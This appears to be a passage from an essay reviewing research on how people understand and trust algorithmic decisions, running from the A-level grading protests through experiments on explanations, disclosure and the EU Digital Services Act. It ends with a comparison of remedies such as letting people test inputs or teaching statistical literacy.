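Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts about the campaign. Some people had lost a tool they depended on and others a relationship, and Lai concluded that the loss of choice turned these individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Even if GPT-5 had been better on every test, users would still have lost that choice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

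### Whether false beliefs cause protest

The central complaints of the A-level pupils and the Stanford medical residents were accurate. This is evidence against false beliefs being the main cause of protests, because protests would then be rare where people understand a system fairly well. The A-level protests were just beginning when Ofqual published its full method on 13 August. Few pupils can have read hundreds of technical pages, but those who did would have found support for their main objection.

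Harm alone does not seem to be enough to provoke protest. Ofqual notes that schools tend to predict grades too optimistically every year, so many pupils get lower exam results than their teachers predicted. They are disappointed, but they don't usually protest. In an ordinary year they have had a chance to show what they can do, whereas in 2020 pupils' grades depended on the results of former pupils they might never have met and on a ranking they had not seen. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, too late for most people who wanted to start university that year.

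The comparison is imperfect because in 2020 everyone could see that a calculation had lowered a specific grade given by a teacher, and the pandemic had already disrupted people's lives. Still, it suggests that harm combined with having no say is enough to produce a protest, without any false belief. #RIPTwitter shows that people may protest even before they are harmed. However, these are famous cases, and nobody has surveyed people before a protest to find out whether those with false beliefs were more likely to join. Such a survey would also need to include people who suffered similar harm but didn't protest.

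Beliefs probably matter more to what protesters demand. If Stanford's residents had accepted that a complex algorithm had malfunctioned, they might have asked for a technical repair instead of the different decision they needed about who should come first. Kolkman (2020), in *F**k the algorithm?*, argues that a "critical audience" like the A-level protesters could do more to counter bias than making algorithms explainable. Such an audience still has to judge what should replace the algorithm. In August 2020, the doubtful belief that had the most effect may have been that teachers' grades were what pupils would have got in the exams. Those grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades by 12.5 percentage points in a year, compared with a change of about one point the year before. Pupils with strict teachers gained less from the protesters' victory than those with generous teachers,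 and could not blame an algorithm for the difference.

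## What explanations and disclosure do to beliefs

Ofqual published hundreds of pages about its formula, but most people who ask how an algorithm judged them get a sentence or two, if anything. Disclosure can make people's beliefs about a system more accurate, raise or lower their trust in it, and make that trust better placed, so that they rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, people who learn exactly how a bad formula works should trust it less, and a reassuring message can raise trust in any formula without teaching people how it works.

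### More understanding, the same trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured understanding and trust separately. They asked 199 American online workers to study an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. One group of workers saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. The others could browse applicants' profiles alongside its decisions. Some of them could also change a profile, for instance by raising a test score, and see whether the decision changed. Some saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up.

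Participants then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so the researchers hid the names of three attributes and asked what raising each one would do.

| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Own rating of understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | – |
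| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Adjustable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 7 |

Being able to change the profiles helped most. Cheng and colleagues write that all four displays raised scores significantly, but their figures do not support this for fixed profiles without a chart. The chart improved people's answers without making them feel they understood more, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the algorithm was.

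None of the displays changed trust. Some participants objected to a machine deciding at all, which a better chart cannot fix, and one wanted to "sell my case to the admissions officer directly". The study cannot show how much trust the algorithm deserved, because the researchers had trained it on 100 invented applicants whom two of them had graded.

Other studies have found that explanations raise trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, which is good only if the systems deserved more trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that interactive explanations affected how much people said they trusted a system, and that too much text or too many numbers tired and confused them.

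### Explaining a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested explanations on students whose own grades were at stake. In a large online course, students graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each of 103 students to receive one of three messages with their grade. The shortest called it "the grade you received from your peers". The second explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for graders' bias and accuracy. The third also gave the original grades and showed how the software had adjusted them.

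The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6. Students counted as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| Message | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the procedure closed the gap in trust between the two groups, and adding the original grades reopened it. But the gap closed partly because trust was lower among the other students, a difference that may be due to chance. Only 30 to 39 people received each message.

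Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the bad result. The idea for the experiment came from a class where the same thing had happened. Students were upset that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others, calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, and became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades.

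The experiment shows what happened to trust, but not whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The shortest message was misleading, since the software had changed the peers' grades. The second message could have corrected that false belief, but nobody tested whether it did. The trust score included students' own ratings of how well they understood the grading. Earlier research gave some reason to trust the procedure, having found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But the same explanation would have reassured students just as well if the procedure had not improved accuracy.

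### Seeing inside a mood meter

After the experiment with the random dial, two of its researchers tested an E-meter that worked. The software looked for 600 words that predicted people's moods and added up their weights. Its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) asked 41 people to write about an emotional experience. Some saw only the dial, while others also saw each word light up in green, orange or red according to its weight.

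People who saw only the dial often had vague or wrong theories of how it worked. One thought it measured typing speed. Those who also saw the colours generally realised that it worked word by word. Seeing the colours lowered people's confidence in the dial when its rating was close to their own, and raised it when the two ratings were more than about 1.3 points apart. In the researchers' statistical model, people whose own rating matched the dial's gave it 7.0 out of 7 for accuracy without the colours and 5.6 with them. When the two ratings were three points apart, the scores were 1.8 and 3.5.

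People became more forgiving when the meter's overall reading was wrong and more critical when it was right. Although this looks like misplaced trust, one correct reading is weak evidence that a meter is good, and the colours gave people dozens of smaller results to judge it by. For example, a participant who had written "I was not thrilled" saw that the meter scored "thrilled" as very positive, which was a reasonable ground for rating it lower even if its overall reading was correct.

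Other objections were less sound. In a separate set of 12 interviews, several students were puzzled that the meter counted "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of the word to low mood. The student quoted in the paper's title had assumed that the meter took a simple ratio of positive to negative words. That theory was partly wrong, because one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, so losing it was a step towards a better theory. Another student reached that better theory after noticing how far the word "upset" moved the dial.

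*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes a larger comparison in which 74 people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with colours to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half preferred each. Among those who chose the plain dial, 24% said that it considered the whole text and not just single words. Both versions ran on the same model, which could not do this, so hiding the details had led these people to overestimate the software.

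Springer and Whittaker propose revealing detail in stages. The meter would first show only its overall rating and a button for finding out how it was calculated. The first press would show a sentence about positive and negative words, the second would show the few words that mattered most, and later presses would show the remaining words and the training data. This would spare people detail they do not want. But someone who is content with a false theory has no reason to press the button, so the design could preserve their trust while leaving the theory uncorrected. The researchers did not test the design.

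### Empty explanations

An experiment from the 1970s suggests that people respond to the form of an explanation as well as its content. Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations, which give no real reason, in a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in computing, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutrition, and ten got placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for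 the algorithm."

Four people chose the salad in each of the groups with explanations, and nobody did in the group without. Eight of the ten who read empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm used the data, compared with six who read real ones and two who read none. So empty explanations may create an illusion of understanding as well as trust. With ten people in a group, though, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as four to none about 9% of the time. The empty text also promised "the best result" from the recommended meal, and people may have been responding to that promise.

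*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a newer experiment, avoids this problem by also giving people an explanation that a language model had written for a different case. Participants judged how large a prediction's error was. They were right 45% of the time with no written explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with the mismatched one, differences small enough to be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the real explanation and to 3.90 with the mismatched one, though the second increase just missed statistical significance.

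Empty explanations can also backfire. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. People can judge a reason about a pop song more easily than one about nutrition, which may be why the results differ.

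### Explanations for wrong outputs

Researchers need to include outputs they know to be wrong to test whether explanations help people judge when to trust a system. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, where 218 people judged six job applicants from their CVs and an AI system's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the individual scores.

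People noticed something wrong with the inaccurate scores and moved away from them, but those who saw explanations moved away less. Explanations made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to move people further from the inaccurate scores, because an explanation could show where a score conflicts with the CV. The explanations may instead have given people a reason to doubt their own judgment. All the inaccurate scores were too low, so the study cannot show whether explanations have the same effect when scores are too high.

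The form of an explanation can also affect how much people rely on a system. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank could tell a rejected borrower that an income of £32,000 would have led to approval, or give a range of incomes that would have. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on an AI significantly more than they did with no explanation only when the explanation gave ranges and they could see all the information the system used. Relying more on a system helps people only when the system is right.

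### Statistical literacy in 20 countries

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries about 12 imagined uses of algorithms. Six had low stakes, such as suggesting a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as choosing whom to hire. Participants rated how likely they were to trust each algorithm and recommend it to others. They also answered 14 questions about statistics.

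Some descriptions included an explanation, which did not affect trust overall. This is weak evidence about explanations in general, because each one was a sentence of jargon. For example, the restaurant app "relies on clustering learning methods and has shown a high predictability accuracy". Even a statistician would learn almost nothing from that about why the app picked a restaurant. The explanations did seem to raise trust slightly among people who knew a lot of statistics, but only when the stakes were low.

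People who knew more about statistics tended to trust algorithms less in high-stakes uses and more in low-stakes ones. With the explanations included, someone who answered all 14 questions correctly would trust a high-stakes algorithm about 0.6 points less, on a scale from 0 to 5, than someone who got none right, and a low-stakes one about 0.6 points more.

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues conclude that statistical literacy lets people evaluate algorithms critically, and they recommend teaching it. Their survey cannot establish either point. They measured literacy without teaching anyone, so people who know statistics may differ in other ways, such as education or occupation. The algorithms were imagined and had no record of success or failure, so the survey cannot show whether the sceptics' lower trust was more justified. Most participants were also young, with an average age of 26, and had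 found the survey through social media.

### Three videos about language models

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. The first video explained that a language model writes by predicting the next word. The second presented language models as tools for everyday tasks, and the third as companions that could connect with people. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

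Only the companion video changed these ratings. Its viewers gave an average of 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and emotions, but not for bodily capacities such as tiredness. The explanation of next-word prediction did not lower the ratings, perhaps because viewers recognized that a system that predicts words may also be able to remember or reason.

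Watching any of the three videos made people more confident in their ratings, whether or not the ratings had changed. All three would therefore look educational to a campaign that measured its success by how sure people felt about AI.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people, who also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs as before. But people gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The word-prediction video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all groups.

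Caution about self-contradictory answers is sensible, but it could not raise anyone's score much in this study because Chen and colleagues had made half of those answers correct. Participants tended to agree with Theta more often when it was wrong, probably because the questions were hard and its wrong answers matched what people already thought.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires both general and individual explanations. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendation systems and the relative importance of each. If users can change those factors, the controls must be easy to reach. Article 26 goes further for advertising and requires platforms to give the main reasons why a person is seeing each advertisement. Platforms must also tell users about restrictions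 on their posts. Cheng and colleagues note that a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions.

A notice can list the factors and still explain little. The study of the act describes one that listed the size and growth rate of the user's employer, the user's location and a guess at the user's seniority, but didn't explain how any of these mattered. Platforms also seem free to leave out minor factors. Someone who suspects their phone is listening could therefore read that an advertisement was aimed at people in their city and remain just as suspicious.

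Studies of whether these legal notices change anyone's beliefs are hard to find. A platform could run one by showing a notice to a random half of its users, then asking all of them to predict which of two posts or advertisements a certain person would see. The difference in correct answers between the two groups would measure how much the notice changed users' understanding. The diet app example suggests that asking only whether users found the notice helpful would not measure this.

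### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it costs | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision | A wrong guess about the reason for a result | Readers may stick closer to a wrong output | Giving a plausible reason that played no part |
| Describing the whole system | False beliefs about what the system considers | Time to read it, and help for people who want to game the system | Listing factors without their effects |
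| Letting people test inputs | Wrong ideas about what a change would do | A few minutes per person, and a tool to build | Searching for false answers that score well |
| Teaching literacy | General errors, such as thinking algorithms are always neutral | Years of teaching, with uncertain results | Blaming users for a badly designed system |
| Building predictable systems | The gap between what people expect and what happens | Possibly some accuracy | Presenting a simple but unfair rule as fair |

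Of the approaches discussed here, letting people test inputs has the best evidence for making beliefs more accurate. It works because people see what the system does instead of taking someone's word for it. A job applicant like Omar could find out in minutes whether confident wording raises his score. But applicants who intend to lie could learn the same thing, and an employer could offer a test version that differs from the software it uses to score applicants. Testing is also harder for a social media feed, where the result depends on other users and changes by the hour. Hints in the interface, like those Eslami and colleagues showed Facebook users, are easier to provide but leave people to guess what they mean.

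Describing the whole system suits people who act for others, such as journalists, regulators and the father who forecast the A-level downgrades. They have the time and skill to find a flaw that affects thousands of people. Partial disclosure can leave out the most important cases, as X's page does for accounts with many labelled posts. An individual explanation is more useful to someone who wants to appeal, if it gives the real reason. Telling people their scores also risks leading them to behave as predicted. Bauer and Gill warn that transparency measures introduced in isolation can have considerable side effects.

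Teaching people about algorithms could help them with many systems at once, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The literacy survey didn't test teaching, and the accurate video didn't change most beliefs or most behaviour. Popowski and colleagues recommend building a system around a criterion that people readily think of and apply as the software does, which would make teaching unnecessary. But a criterion can be easy to predict and still be bad, as it would be if a bank lent only to people in rich neighbourhoods.

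None of the five directly tells people how often the system is wrong, which is what they most need to know to decide when to trust it. A hiring manager who knew that a program wrongly scored one in three applicants with unusual careers could check those applicants more carefully, even without understanding the program. Explanations that expressed a language model's uncertainty helped people in a similar way.
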